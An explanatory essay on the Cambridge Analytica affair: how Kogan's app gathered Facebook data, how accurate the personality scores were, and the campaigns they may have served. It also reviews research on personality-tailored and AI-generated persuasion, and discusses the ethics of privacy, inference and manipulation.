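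It is unclear whether SCL received the raw data as well. Kogan says that GSR gave SCL personality scores, demographic details, friendship links and the Likes for those 500 pages, or about 4 percent of each person's Likes. The FTC found that GSR also handed over the data it had used to train its personality model. SCL could have tried to build its own model from that data, and the ICO found evidence that SCL had discussed doing so. An inventory from September 2015 lists 570 data points on Facebook Likes for each of 30 million people, which is roughly what one would expect from the 500 pages.

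Cambridge Analytica added all this to a database of voter files and consumer records it had bought from commercial suppliers. Its analysts used free, widely available software to score voters on further traits, such as partisanship, and to group similar people for advertisers to target. The ICO saw no sign of proprietary technology in this work. The company claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. None of the datasets in the 2015 inventory covered more than 160 million people, though the inventory may be incomplete.

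### Exposure and collapse

*The Guardian* reported on Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in December 2015, and Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete it. Kogan certified in the first half of 2016 that he had deleted it, and he testified that Facebook did nothing to check. Joseph Chancellor, his partner in GSR, had started working at Facebook a month before the article appeared.

SCL was slower to delete the data. Its staff searched the company's servers in early 2016 and deleted what they found. On 3 April 2017 Nix signed a certificate stating that all of the data had been deleted, but around the same time employees were still deleting more, including a database called "kogan_import". SCL therefore still had at least some of the data well over a year after Facebook demanded its deletion. Facebook did not tell the people affected during this time, and Fortune (2018) reported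 the accusation that it had known for two years.

On 16 March 2018, Grewal (2018), a Facebook lawyer, announced in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* that Facebook had suspended both companies. *The Observer* and *The New York Times* then published disclosures by Wylie, who had left SCL in 2014. The German broadcaster DW quoted him as saying that the company had built models to exploit what it knew about people and "target their inner demons". Grewal replied that it was "completely false" to call the incident a data breach, because nobody had broken into any system and everyone involved had consented. He was right that nobody had hacked Facebook, but participants' friends had not authorised the app, and the FTC later found that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had obtained even the participants' consent by deception.

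The ICO searched Cambridge Analytica's offices on the night of 23 March and found passwords on Post-it notes on the walls. The company went into administration on 3 May, less than seven weeks after Wylie's disclosures.

### How many people were affected?

In March 2018, newspapers reported that 50 million Facebook accounts were affected. In April, *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018) raised the figure to as many as 87 million. Mark Zuckerberg explained in remarks published by AdExchanger that Facebook had no logs from when the app ran, so it calculated the largest friend list each user could have had. TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook* puts the number of Americans at about 70.5 million. Cambridge Analytica disputed the total.

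These figures measure different things:

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000–270,000 | FTC | People in the US who authorised the app |
| About 300,000 | ICO | People worldwide who used the app |
| About 30 million | ICO and Kogan | Americans whose data GSR gave to SCL |
| 50 million | *The Observer* and *The New York Times*, quoted by DW | Accounts from which the company had "harvested data" |
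| 50–65 million | FTC | Friends of the app's US users |
| Up to 87 million | Facebook | Everyone worldwide whose data the app could have reached, including its users |

The 87 million is thus an upper limit on the number of people whose data GSR might have collected. The best estimate of how many people Cambridge Analytica received data about is 30 million, since Kogan's testimony and the company's inventory agree on it. The FTC also counted at least 30 million identifiable Americans in the data. Kogan said he gave SCL records only for people who reported a location in the United States.

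### How accurate were the scores?

Kogan called his scores "highly inaccurate". He estimated that they were right about all five traits for about 1 percent of people and wrong about all five for about 6 percent. He did not define "right" in his written evidence. If the traits were independent, both figures would mean that a single score was right a little over 40 percent of the time (0.40⁵ is about 1 percent, and 0.57⁵ is about 6 percent). A coin toss would correctly place someone above or below average about half the time, so he had presumably sorted people into at least three groups, such as low, middle and high.

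He also said that the scores were better than random guesses but worse than assuming that everyone is average. He explained this to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee by imagining a prediction of Americans' ages:

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Guess an age at random | 27 years |
| Guess 41, the average, for everyone | 19 years |
| Predict age as accurately as GSR predicted personality | 18 years |
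| Spread those predictions out to match the real range of ages | 22 years |

A model with weak evidence makes the smallest errors by keeping its estimates close to the average, so it would predict that nearly everyone was middle-aged. Spreading the estimates out restores the young and the old but also enlarges the mistakes. When the estimates vary as widely as the real values, the typical error is:

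σ × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

Here σ is the typical error from guessing the average for everyone, which is 19 years in Kogan's example, and *r* is the correlation between estimates and real values. A correlation of 0 gives his error of 27 years. An error of 22 years requires a correlation of about 0.33, which gives an error of 18 years before the estimates are spread out.

Kogan's figures therefore imply that his model was about as good as the published ones, whose correlations averaged between 0.30 and 0.34. By this formula, any spread-out estimates with a correlation below 0.5 do worse than guessing the average, so his comparison is less damning than it sounds. Such estimates can still rank people better than chance, which is enough for an advertiser who only wants a better-than-random audience.

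The ICO was also sceptical. It found that SCL's own models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. In internal messages, some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the company was telling outsiders.

Kogan had a better argument that the project was a waste of money. To advertise to extraverts on Facebook, he said, a campaign could give 10,000 people a personality questionnaire and upload the email addresses of the 2,000 most extraverted. Facebook would then use far more data than page Likes to find similar users across the site. Such advertisements might still not have persuaded anyone. Kogan said SCL had never told him it wanted to run Facebook advertisements.

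### The American campaigns

SCL bought the data for use in American elections. Kogan knew this but said he was not told which candidates it was for. The committee's chair read him an internal SCL email about collecting data for a political fund run by John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the United Nations. The FTC found that SCL had added questions on national security to some of the surveys because the subject interested one of its American clients, whom the FTC left unnamed.

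Kogan testified that SCL admitted to him that it had used the data in Ted Cruz's campaign for the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. He had also heard that the campaign was unhappy with the product, although SCL had told him its clients were very positive.

The evidence that Cambridge Analytica used the data for Donald Trump's campaign is weaker. The company worked for Trump later in 2016, but Kogan thought it unlikely that it had used his data, because the data had disappointed Cruz's campaign and Facebook was demanding its deletion. Facebook's demand is a less convincing reason now that the ICO has established that staff were still deleting the data in April 2017, five months after the election, though this doesn't show that they had used it for Trump. In 2018 the ICO wrote that Cambridge Analytica had used some of the data to target voters during the "2016 US Presidential campaign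 process", which could refer to Cruz's campaign alone. The ICO was more cautious in its 2020 letter, where it suspected that the data had played a part in the presidential election but could not determine which of it, if any, had been used in a particular campaign. It did find signs that the company had used similar personality models with data from the Republican National Committee.

American investigators might have learned more from the same records. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it could not obtain Cambridge Analytica's communications because the British authorities had seized them. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, told a UK Parliament hearing that the Senate committee had never asked her office for them.

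Cambridge Analytica's denials do little to settle the question. Nix, who had signed the contract with GSR, told the Commons committee that GSR had not supplied his company with any data. Kogan called that claim a "total fabrication". Wylie says in *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Chris Wylie* that Nix also told the US Congress that the firm neither possessed nor used Facebook data.

### The Brexit referendum

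The ICO concluded that campaigners could not have used GSR's data in the 2016 Brexit referendum, because the data SCL received was about American voters. It found evidence that SCL and GSR had intended in 2014 to target British voters the same way, but the plan apparently went no further.

Cambridge Analytica had dealings with Leave.EU, one of the groups campaigning for Brexit. One of its directors appeared at a Leave.EU press conference in November 2015, and people on both sides later said that the two had worked together. When the ICO investigated, both organisations said that they had only held preliminary discussions, and in 2018 the ICO accepted this. In one passage of its 2020 letter, the ICO described only initial enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party (UKIP), but in another it wrote that Cambridge Analytica seemed to have done "a limited amount of work" for Leave.EU on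 UKIP membership data. Neither passage concerns Facebook profiles.

Suspicion also fell on AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that had built campaign software for SCL and placed advertisements for SCL's American clients. SCL's website had listed the company as "SCL Canada", and it worked for Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit. The ICO found that the two companies were close but legally separate, and that AggregateIQ had targeted Vote Leave's advertisements using the campaign's own data and Facebook's standard tools. It found no evidence that Cambridge Analytica had given AggregateIQ any personal data.

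When the letter came out, some supporters of Brexit treated it as proof that there had been no wrongdoing. Byline Times (2020) objected that it was a limited reply to questions from a parliamentary committee. That is fair, because the ICO based its conclusions on the records it could recover and the witnesses who would talk to it, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. Byline Times also said that informed critics had never alleged a connection between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns. That goes too far, since the ICO had specifically investigated an allegation that the company provided data analytics to Leave.EU.

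## Does tailoring messages to personality change what people do?

Cambridge Analytica's personality scores were probably about as accurate as the published ones, but a score is only useful to a campaign if it helps change someone's behaviour. That requires people with different personalities to respond differently to the same message, by enough to matter despite the errors in the scores.

Psychologists had some laboratory evidence that messages tailored to personality are more persuasive before anyone tested the idea on a large scale. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment in which people were keener to buy a mobile phone when the marketing message suited their personality. But most such experiments were small, and the participants only said what they would do.

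The answer also depends on what the tailored message is compared with. Among introverts, a message written for introverts may easily beat one written for extraverts. But an advertiser would normally also consider sending one good message to everybody.

### Three campaigns on Facebook

Matz and colleagues ran three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes but not by their personality. The researchers therefore used the myPersonality data to calculate the average personality of the people who Liked each page, and picked the ten pages with the highest average on a trait and the ten with the lowest. The introverted pages included "Stargate" and "Computers", and the extraverted pages included "Making People Laugh" and the band Slightly Stoopid. They directed advertisements at people associated with these pages. They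 never estimated any individual's personality, so their method was much cruder than the 2013 model.

The first campaign advertised cosmetics for a British beauty retailer and targeted only women. Some advertisements were meant for extraverts ("Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)") and others for introverts ("Beauty doesn't have to shout"). Each audience received both kinds, so the researchers could compare matching and mismatching advertisements. The second campaign did the same for a crossword app, using openness instead of extraversion.

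The third promoted a puzzle game to people connected with similar games, such as FarmVille. The company already advertised to this audience, which turned out to be introverted on average. The researchers compared the company's usual text, which began "Ready? FIRE!", with a calmer one that read "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

The rates below come from the counts in the paper:

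| Product | Compared with | Tailored message, per 100,000 people | Other message, per 100,000 people | Relative gain | People reached per extra sale or install |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics | Mismatching advertisement | 15.1 purchases | 9.8 purchases | 54% | About 19,000 |
| Crossword app | Mismatching advertisement | 661 installs | 507 installs | 30% | About 650 |
| Puzzle game | Company's usual advertisement | 374 installs | 324 installs | 15% | About 2,000 |

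The paper's abstract reports up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases, but these figures come from different campaigns. Matching messages to personality increased clicks by nearly 40 percent for the crossword app. For the cosmetics, it increased purchases by about half but made no difference to clicks.

The cosmetics campaign reached 3.1 million women and produced 390 orders. At the rates in the table, it would have produced about 470 if every woman had seen a matching advertisement and about 310 if every woman had seen a mismatching one. The difference of about 160 orders is small for an audience of that size, but it would still matter to a retailer, because each order cost about £8 in advertising with matching messages and nearly £13 with mismatching ones.

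The gain also varied with personality. Introverts bought almost twice as often after seeing the introverted advertisement (15.9 purchases per 100,000 versus 8.1). Extraverts bought about a quarter more often after seeing the extraverted one, but there were so few purchases that this gap could be due to chance. In the crossword campaign, the whole gain came from people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the advertisement aimed at people low in openness, though this could also be due to chance.

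Neither of these campaigns included a neutral advertisement, so the results can't show whether matching messages attracted people or mismatched ones put them off. The third campaign did include the company's ordinary advertisement, but it had only one audience, so the calmer text may have been better overall and would have sold the game to extraverts too. Matz and colleagues used further analysis to argue that this could not be the whole explanation.

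They also considered their results conservative because one Like gives less information about a person than a full history of Likes. That is fair, but they had also chosen the most extreme pages they could find, and they acknowledged that people nearer the average might respond differently. Fans of *Stargate* also differ from fans of a party band in many ways besides extraversion, and any of those differences might affect which advertisement they prefer.

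### Did Facebook's delivery system distort the results?

In an experiment, researchers assign people to groups at random so that the groups differ only in how they are treated. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in a letter to *PNAS*, which had published the study, that Facebook advertising does not assign people at random. The advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook decides who in that audience sees the advertisement.

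*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta runs an automatic auction each time a user is due to see an advertisement. The result depends on how much each advertiser has bid and on a prediction of how likely that user is to respond to each advertisement. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people.

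To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that older women buy cosmetics from the retailer at a rate of 20 per 100,000 and younger women at a rate of 10, whatever the advertisement says. If older women make up 80 percent of one advertisement's audience and 20 percent of the other's, the first will bring in 18 orders per 100,000 people and the second 12. The first advertisement will appear to be 50 percent better, although the wording had no effect.

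Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was very unlikely to explain their results. The design of the first two campaigns partly guards against that explanation. In the cosmetics campaign, each kind of advertisement did better with the audience it was written for. If Facebook had simply found better customers for one advertisement, that advertisement should have done better with both audiences. The researchers also reported in the original paper that the results held after they adjusted for age.

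But the protection is incomplete, because Facebook predicts how each user will respond to a particular advertisement. Within the introverted audience, it could have picked out people unusually likely to respond to the introverted advertisement, and likewise for the extraverts. Adjusting for age would remove only the age-related part of this effect. The numbers for the crossword campaign are also far from an even random split. Among people low in openness, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 and the mismatching one 8,926. Differences in bids or budgets could explain that gap, so it does not prove that the two groups were different kinds of people, but it makes the comparison harder to trust.

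Later evidence supports the general objection. Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Facebook's parent company Meta, examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared campaigns on its platforms in spring 2025. Gordon, who had signed the critical letter, was a co-author. If the people who saw the competing advertisements had been alike, about 5 percent of the comparisons between them would have shown a statistically significant difference by chance, but 25 percent did. Meta's other main kind of test, which withholds an advertisement from a random group of users and compares them with the rest, showed no such imbalance.

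This does not tell us how biased the 2017 campaigns were, because they ran years earlier and advertisers set up the tests in different ways. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in the few tests where the competing campaigns had identical settings, including where the advertisements appeared on the site. But Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, warn that advertisers cannot detect how the platform has mixed the users. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (2025) reviews 133 published academic studies that used such tests and concludes that most were wrongly presented as randomised experiments.

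The 2017 study therefore remains good evidence that advertisers can use Likes to sell more products, but it is weaker evidence that matching the message to personality caused the extra sales. The distinction may not matter to an advertiser, but it matters a great deal in judging whether Cambridge Analytica had discovered a new means of persuasion.

### Hersh, Wylie and the 2016 election

The US Senate Judiciary Committee heard both views of Cambridge Analytica on 16 May 2018. Eitan Hersh, a Tufts University political scientist who uses large voter databases in his research, doubted that the company could have had much effect. Mcneil (2018), in *Did Cambridge Analytica sway the election?*, quotes him as saying it "strikes me as implausible" that the company could predict personality from Likes and then use the predictions to target advertisements effectively. In written answers to the committee's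 later questions, he named the link between Likes and personality as the first of two obstacles.

Christopher Wylie, the source of the "inner demons" remark, testified at the same hearing. Courthouse News reports that he called for regulation of social media companies. In his *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2018), Wylie treated the affair as a threat to democracy and urged the United States to defend its own democracy if it wanted to defend democracy abroad.

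Wylie and Hersh were partly talking about different things. A company can misuse people's data, and deserve punishment for it, without winning a single vote. Hersh has the better case on whether the targeting worked, though not quite for the reason he put first. Likes do predict personality better than chance, though not by much for any one person. The step from a personality score to a changed vote is weaker, and Wylie's inside knowledge of it is limited because he left SCL in 2014, before the 2016 campaigns.

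### Experiments with political advertisements

In *Using a personality-profiling algorithm to investigate political microtargeting* (2022), Zarouali and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam used a program to estimate participants' extraversion from text they had written, then showed them political advertisements that either suited their personality or did not. The experiment took place on a website the researchers had built to resemble Facebook, according to DutchNews' *Micro-targeting can influence voting choice, UvA research project shows* (2020). The researchers expected introverts to be more sensitive to gloomy messages. In a second experiment, they used more emotional advertisements. Both times, matching advertisements persuaded people more than mismatching ones.

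This experiment has two advantages over the Facebook campaigns. The researchers controlled who saw which advertisement, so no delivery system could influence the audience for each one. They also tested inferring personality and targeting messages together, because the personality scores came from a program rather than a questionnaire.

*Twenty Years of Personality Computing*, the 2025 survey of the field, cites this study for the much larger claim that such algorithms have powerfully persuaded voters in elections. The study cannot support that claim, because its participants were volunteers on an imitation website. The researchers measured responses to a questionnaire, not votes, and did not study an election campaign. The experiments also tested only one trait, and the advertisements agreed with what participants already preferred. Tom Dobber, one of the researchers, made a more modest claim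 than the survey. He told a Dutch broadcaster that microtargeting could not get a supporter of the right-wing VVD to vote for the green party GroenLinks, but that it "could be the final push" for a voter choosing a party.

Zarouali and colleagues compared a matching message with a mismatching one, but campaigns don't usually face that choice. Tappin and colleagues (2023) made a more useful comparison in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They first showed survey participants a range of advertisements about American policy issues and measured how much each one changed people's opinions. A machine-learning program used the results to work out which advertisement was best for each kind of person, based on characteristics such as age and party affiliation. The researchers then showed new participants either the advertisement the program picked for them,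 the single advertisement that had done best overall, or one chosen at random.

When all the advertisements were about the same policy, microtargeting was on average at least 70 percent more persuasive than the alternatives. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies, and it was smaller in a second study, where the program selected which policy to advertise. The researchers also found no evidence that using more than one characteristic helped. A campaign that tests its advertisements properly might therefore get most of the benefit from one fact about each voter, such as which party they support, without buying thousands of data points. Many American campaigns can get party support from voter records.

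### Messages written by language models

Until recently, tailoring was also limited because someone had to write every version. Large language models such as ChatGPT can write a different message for each person at almost no cost. In 2024, three teams tested whether this would make tailoring more effective, using models that are now several generations old.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) includes an experiment in which participants read iPhone advertisements that ChatGPT had written to appeal to people with different personality traits. More extraverted people rated the extraverted advertisement higher and said they would pay more for the phone, with each standard deviation of extraversion associated with an extra $33. The corresponding figure for openness was $19, which was not statistically significant. Participants only said what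 they would pay and did not have to buy the phone, so the experiment did not measure sales.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with about 2,850 people in Britain. Each person saw ten Facebook-style political advertisements and rated how persuasive each one was from 1 to 5. People tended to find an advertisement more persuasive when it matched their own level of openness, the personality trait studied. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports later experiments in which people still preferred matching advertisements after an explicit warning.

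People can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their minds, however. Simchon and colleagues defended their measure with a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with people's attitudes or intentions. The correlation is real, but it accounts for only 17 percent of the variance, and people do not always vote as they intend.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured changes in opinion in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Their 8,587 participants gave demographic details and political views. Some then read a message on one of four issues that OpenAI's GPT-4 had tailored to this information, while others read a GPT-4 message written without it. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points on average and the untailored ones by 6.2. The difference was not statistically significant, so tailoring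 had no detectable benefit.

The studies differ in both the information used for tailoring and the outcomes measured, and either difference could explain why their results seem to disagree. Matz et al. and Simchon et al. tailored messages to personality and asked people for ratings or for the amount they would pay. Hackenburg and Margetts tailored messages to demographics and political views and measured opinions.

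*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites another well-known result, from an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. This result is also easy to misread, because comparing a model that has personal data with a human mixes the effect of the data with the model's skill. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers have to compare the same model with and without it.

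### Isolating the effect of personal data

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) made that comparison for conversations about politics, in three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The simplest of the three ways of tailoring was to include in the model's instructions how strongly the participant agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the participant's explanation of that view. The researchers also trained models on conversations together with personal information, which now included age, gender, education, ideology and party affiliation.

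In the third method, a second program, called a reward model, predicted how persuasive several possible replies would be, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest score. In a random half of the personalised cases, the reward model was given the participant's details. If the details were valuable, the replies it chose with them should have been more persuasive than those it chose without them.

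Personalisation had only a small effect in the experiments that *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises. The model's size, further training and instructions to use a particular rhetorical strategy had larger effects. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and the choice of instructions increased it by as much as 27 percent, although neither method requires any information about the recipient.

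None of the three methods used Big Five scores, so the experiments did not test psychological targeting itself, but they do make it harder to believe that it has large effects. The models had information about what a person thought about the issue and why, which would seem more useful in an argument than a rough estimate of the person's extraversion. Perhaps personality affects the tone people like rather than the arguments they accept. But the personality studies mostly provide evidence that people like the tone, which would not show that it changes their opinions.

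*Sensed but Not Told* describes recent experiments that varied the personality a chatbot expressed when it asked people to donate to charity. This changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it, but had no consistent effect on whether they gave. The experiments did not tailor the chatbot's personality to the user's.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments that compared tailored donation appeals with generic ones. Tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second experiment but not in the first. In both experiments, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. In studies that compare only matching and mismatching messages, such as the cosmetics campaign, some of the apparent benefit of a match may therefore be harm done by the mismatch. A campaign with inaccurate profiles could also do worse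 than one with no profiles.

The subject of the message may matter as well. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) describes the effectiveness of personality-tailored messages from language models as inconsistent across contexts. A positive result for messages about a phone or a crossword is therefore weak evidence that tailoring would work for messages about taxation or immigration.

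### How a small effect adds up

Errors in the profiles considerably reduce the effect of tailoring messages, so any calculation of whether it could decide an election should include them. People often argue that even a tiny effect could decide the result, because elections can be very close.

With invented numbers, suppose a campaign can reach one million undecided voters, half of them introverts and half extraverts. A neutral advertisement wins over 10 voters in every 1,000, one that matches the voter's personality wins over 12, and one that mismatches it wins over 8. Given the evidence above, a gain of a fifth over a neutral message is a generous assumption.

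If the campaign sends everyone the neutral advertisement, it wins 10,000 votes. If it knows everyone's personality perfectly, it wins 12,000, a gain of 2,000. But suppose it has to estimate personality from Likes, with a correlation of 0.4 between its estimates and the real trait. It will then put about 63 percent of voters on the correct side of the average, and the other 37 percent will get the wrong advertisement:

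630,000 × 0.012 + 370,000 × 0.008 = 7,560 + 2,960 = 10,520 votes

The gain has fallen from 2,000 votes to 520. In general, if *p* is the share of people the campaign classifies correctly, its gain is (2*p* − 1) times what it would gain by classifying everyone correctly. At 50 percent accuracy, which is no better than guessing, the gain is zero.

A gain of 520 votes could still matter. If all of these voters would otherwise have chosen the opponent, the margin changes by 1,040, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

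But this estimate assumes that every voter sees the advertisement, stays persuaded until polling day and then votes, and that the opposing campaign does not respond in kind. It also treats mild and extreme introverts alike. If people near the average care less about whether an advertisement matches their personality, misjudging them loses fewer votes, and the gain might be closer to 800 votes than to 520.

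*The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) combined 41 studies of inferring personality and of tailoring messages to it. It found that digital footprints predicted only about 5 percent of the variance in personality, a correlation of about 0.22, which is lower than the averages in the earlier meta-analyses. A correlation that low would put 57 percent of voters on the correct side and reduce the campaign's gain to about 280 votes.

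Perla and colleagues found that the messages had negligible effects on behaviour. After they controlled for flaws in the studies' design and evaluation, the combined effect of inferring personality and targeting messages was close to zero. An average across cosmetics, politics and other subjects could hide a few cases where tailoring works, and only some of the 41 studies tested messages. But if they are right, even the example's estimate of 2 extra votes per 1,000 is too high.

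The imaginary campaign could also win votes more easily by testing a few neutral advertisements, which requires no personality data. If it found one that won over 11 voters in every 1,000 instead of 10, it would gain 1,000 votes, nearly twice as many as it gets from the profiles.

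## What was the wrong: taking the data, inferring the traits or manipulating people?

People complained that Cambridge Analytica acquired data that users had shared for other purposes, inferred traits they had not disclosed, and tried to influence them in ways they could not see. Only the third complaint concerns persuasion, which means the first two could hold even if psychological targeting hardly works. Each rests on a different argument, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

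### Data taken out of its setting

The first complaint draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2007) presented as a way to explain why some movements of personal information cause a public outcry and others do not. The textbook *Bit by Bit* gives the example that many people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. Secrecy can't explain the difference, because the doctor discloses the records in both cases.

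Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information by five features: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Consider the imaginary cousin in West Virginia whose relative took GSR's survey:

| Feature | What he might have expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Himself | Himself |
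| Sender | Himself | Facebook, through his relative's use of the app |
| Recipient | Friends and visitors to his profile | GSR, and then SCL |
| Information | Pages he Liked | His Likes, name, birthday and city, and then a personality score |
| Terms | Sociable, and by his own choice | Commercial, and without his knowledge |

The argument then runs:

1. People share information in settings that have norms about who may receive it and on what terms.
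2. A transfer that breaks those norms violates their privacy, unless the good it does is enough to justify it.
3. The transfer from Facebook to GSR and SCL broke the norms, and no such good justified it.

Without the exception in the second premise, the theory would condemn every new use of data, including many useful ones. Nissenbaum asks whose interests a transfer affects, which ethical and political values are at stake, and whether the transfer serves the purposes of the setting. A doctor who reports an infectious disease against the patient's wishes may still serve the purposes of medicine. GSR is hard to defend in this way because the friends gained nothing.

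Collecting page Likes could be wrong even though they were often public. Nissenbaum points out that one company recording the contents of a shopper's trolley every time is not equivalent to ten people who each glimpse it on different days. A protester can also look back at a passer-by, but not at whoever is watching through a surveillance camera.

Facebook's lawyer replied that everyone involved had consented. For the friends, that is true only if the survey participant could consent for them or if they consented by leaving a privacy setting alone. Neither is convincing. A woman may tell a colleague that her cousin likes fishing, but that doesn't entitle her to give a company a list of everything he has Liked. And leaving a setting on isn't consent if the person has never heard of it.

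Consent is also only one of the terms that can govern a transfer of data. Nissenbaum notes that people were outraged by who received the data as well as by the lack of consent. *Rethinking privacy in the age of psychological targeting* (LSE Business Review, 2019), by Matz, Kosinski and Ruth Appel, cites a survey in which 75 percent of social media users accepted targeting for event recommendations but only 37 percent for political messages.

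Contextual integrity is less helpful when people disagree about the norms. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Diamantis (2025) cites the sociologist James Rule's objection that conscientious analysts could apply the theory to the same facts and reach different conclusions. Diamantis fears that companies would usually win such arguments in court because they have more money and experience. Facebook could have argued that the friend permission was itself the norm by 2014, since apps had used it for years. That would not have excused GSR, because Facebook's policy prohibited commercial use of the data. A university app that used the same permission to study friendship would be harder to judge.

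### Traits that people had not disclosed

The second complaint would apply even if a company had obtained all of its data honestly:

1. People are entitled to decide who learns certain things about them, such as their sexual orientation or the state of their mental health.
2. Sharing a Like does not amount to sharing whatever a computer can infer from it.
3. Anyone who infers such a thing without the person's knowledge takes that decision away from them.

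Matz, Appel and Kosinski accept the second premise. They write that someone may be happy to endorse a news site publicly but consider the political views a model infers from that endorsement private. Companies, however, often assume that they may infer anything they like from data they hold legitimately. Nissenbaum suggests applying stricter rules to the original data. If a shop can tell from purchases of vitamins and toiletries that a customer is pregnant, it should perhaps treat those purchases as carefully as news of a pregnancy. This would be very demanding, because nearly everything people do online is related to something sensitive.

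Refusing to share data offers little protection. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes how the American retailer Target learned to identify pregnant customers. The company studied the purchases of the few women who had signed up for its baby shower registry, then looked for the same pattern among its other customers. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who disclose something make it possible to infer the same thing about everyone else. In an extreme example, GSR's survey of about 270,000 participants helped it score some 30 million people, roughly 110 for each participant.

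The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff calls what these people lose "predictive privacy". In *The Predictive Privacy Project*, he writes that someone violates it by predicting sensitive information about a person without their knowledge and against their will, by comparing them with many others. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) points out that the data about those others can be anonymous. Removing names from a dataset may therefore protect the volunteers in it, but it doesn't protect the strangers whom a model trained on it will assess.

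Inferences from social media data are harder to anticipate than the ones people make about each other every day. People have some idea of what a friend might notice, such as that they are unhappy, and can act accordingly. Hardly anyone could guess which traits a computer model might predict from their taste in curly fries. Nissenbaum reports that companies defend their inferences as an exercise of the right to think and reason, and banning inference altogether would be absurd. But the complaint is stronger when someone acts on the inference, and most of Mühlhoff's examples, such as credit scoring and automated hiring, involve decisions about the person.

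### Influence that people cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion with the example of a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late. She persuades them if she argues that they will earn more commission or offers overtime pay, and coerces them if she threatens to fire them. In both cases they know what she is doing and make the decision themselves. Manipulation, by contrast, is hidden influence, which affects people's decisions without their knowing.

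Susser and colleagues look for three features in a manipulative practice: it is hidden, it exploits a weakness in how people decide, and it targets particular people. Only the first is essential. Their case against Cambridge Analytica is roughly this:

1. Hidden influence interferes with people's ability to act for reasons they recognise as their own.
2. A political advertisement tailored to a secret estimate of someone's personality is a hidden influence.
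3. Cambridge Analytica used such advertisements.

Manipulation threatens autonomy, people's ability to govern their own lives. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), describes this as a deeper harm than any financial loss. It borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would choose better. For the same reason, the article holds that someone can manipulate a voter who would have voted the same way anyway.

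The third premise is weaker than they suggest. They write that Cambridge Analytica did these things "by its own account", but they are quoting Christopher Wylie's remark about "inner demons", and Wylie had left the company in 2014. Nix's sales talks are better evidence of what the company said it did. *Michal Kosinski*, a profile for *Times Higher Education* (Morgan, 2018), describes one of Nix's examples, a gun-rights advertisement that showed a burglary to a "neurotic and conscientious audience". But the ICO could not establish which campaigns, if any, had used GSR's data.

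Susser and colleagues also call it "incontrovertible" that the company's methods worked at some level, though the later experiments cast doubt on this. But their argument doesn't need the claim, because they deliberately judge practices instead of results. They do so because it is hard to prove that someone has changed a particular person's decision. An attempt to manipulate voters can be wrong even if it fails, just as attempted theft is wrong.

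Other philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. Moti Gorin gives the example of an employee who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues reply that if she cannot resist, he has coerced her, and if she can resist but gives in, she has simply acted on bad reasons. This reply seems too lenient towards the employee, who exploits her weakness whether or not he hides it.

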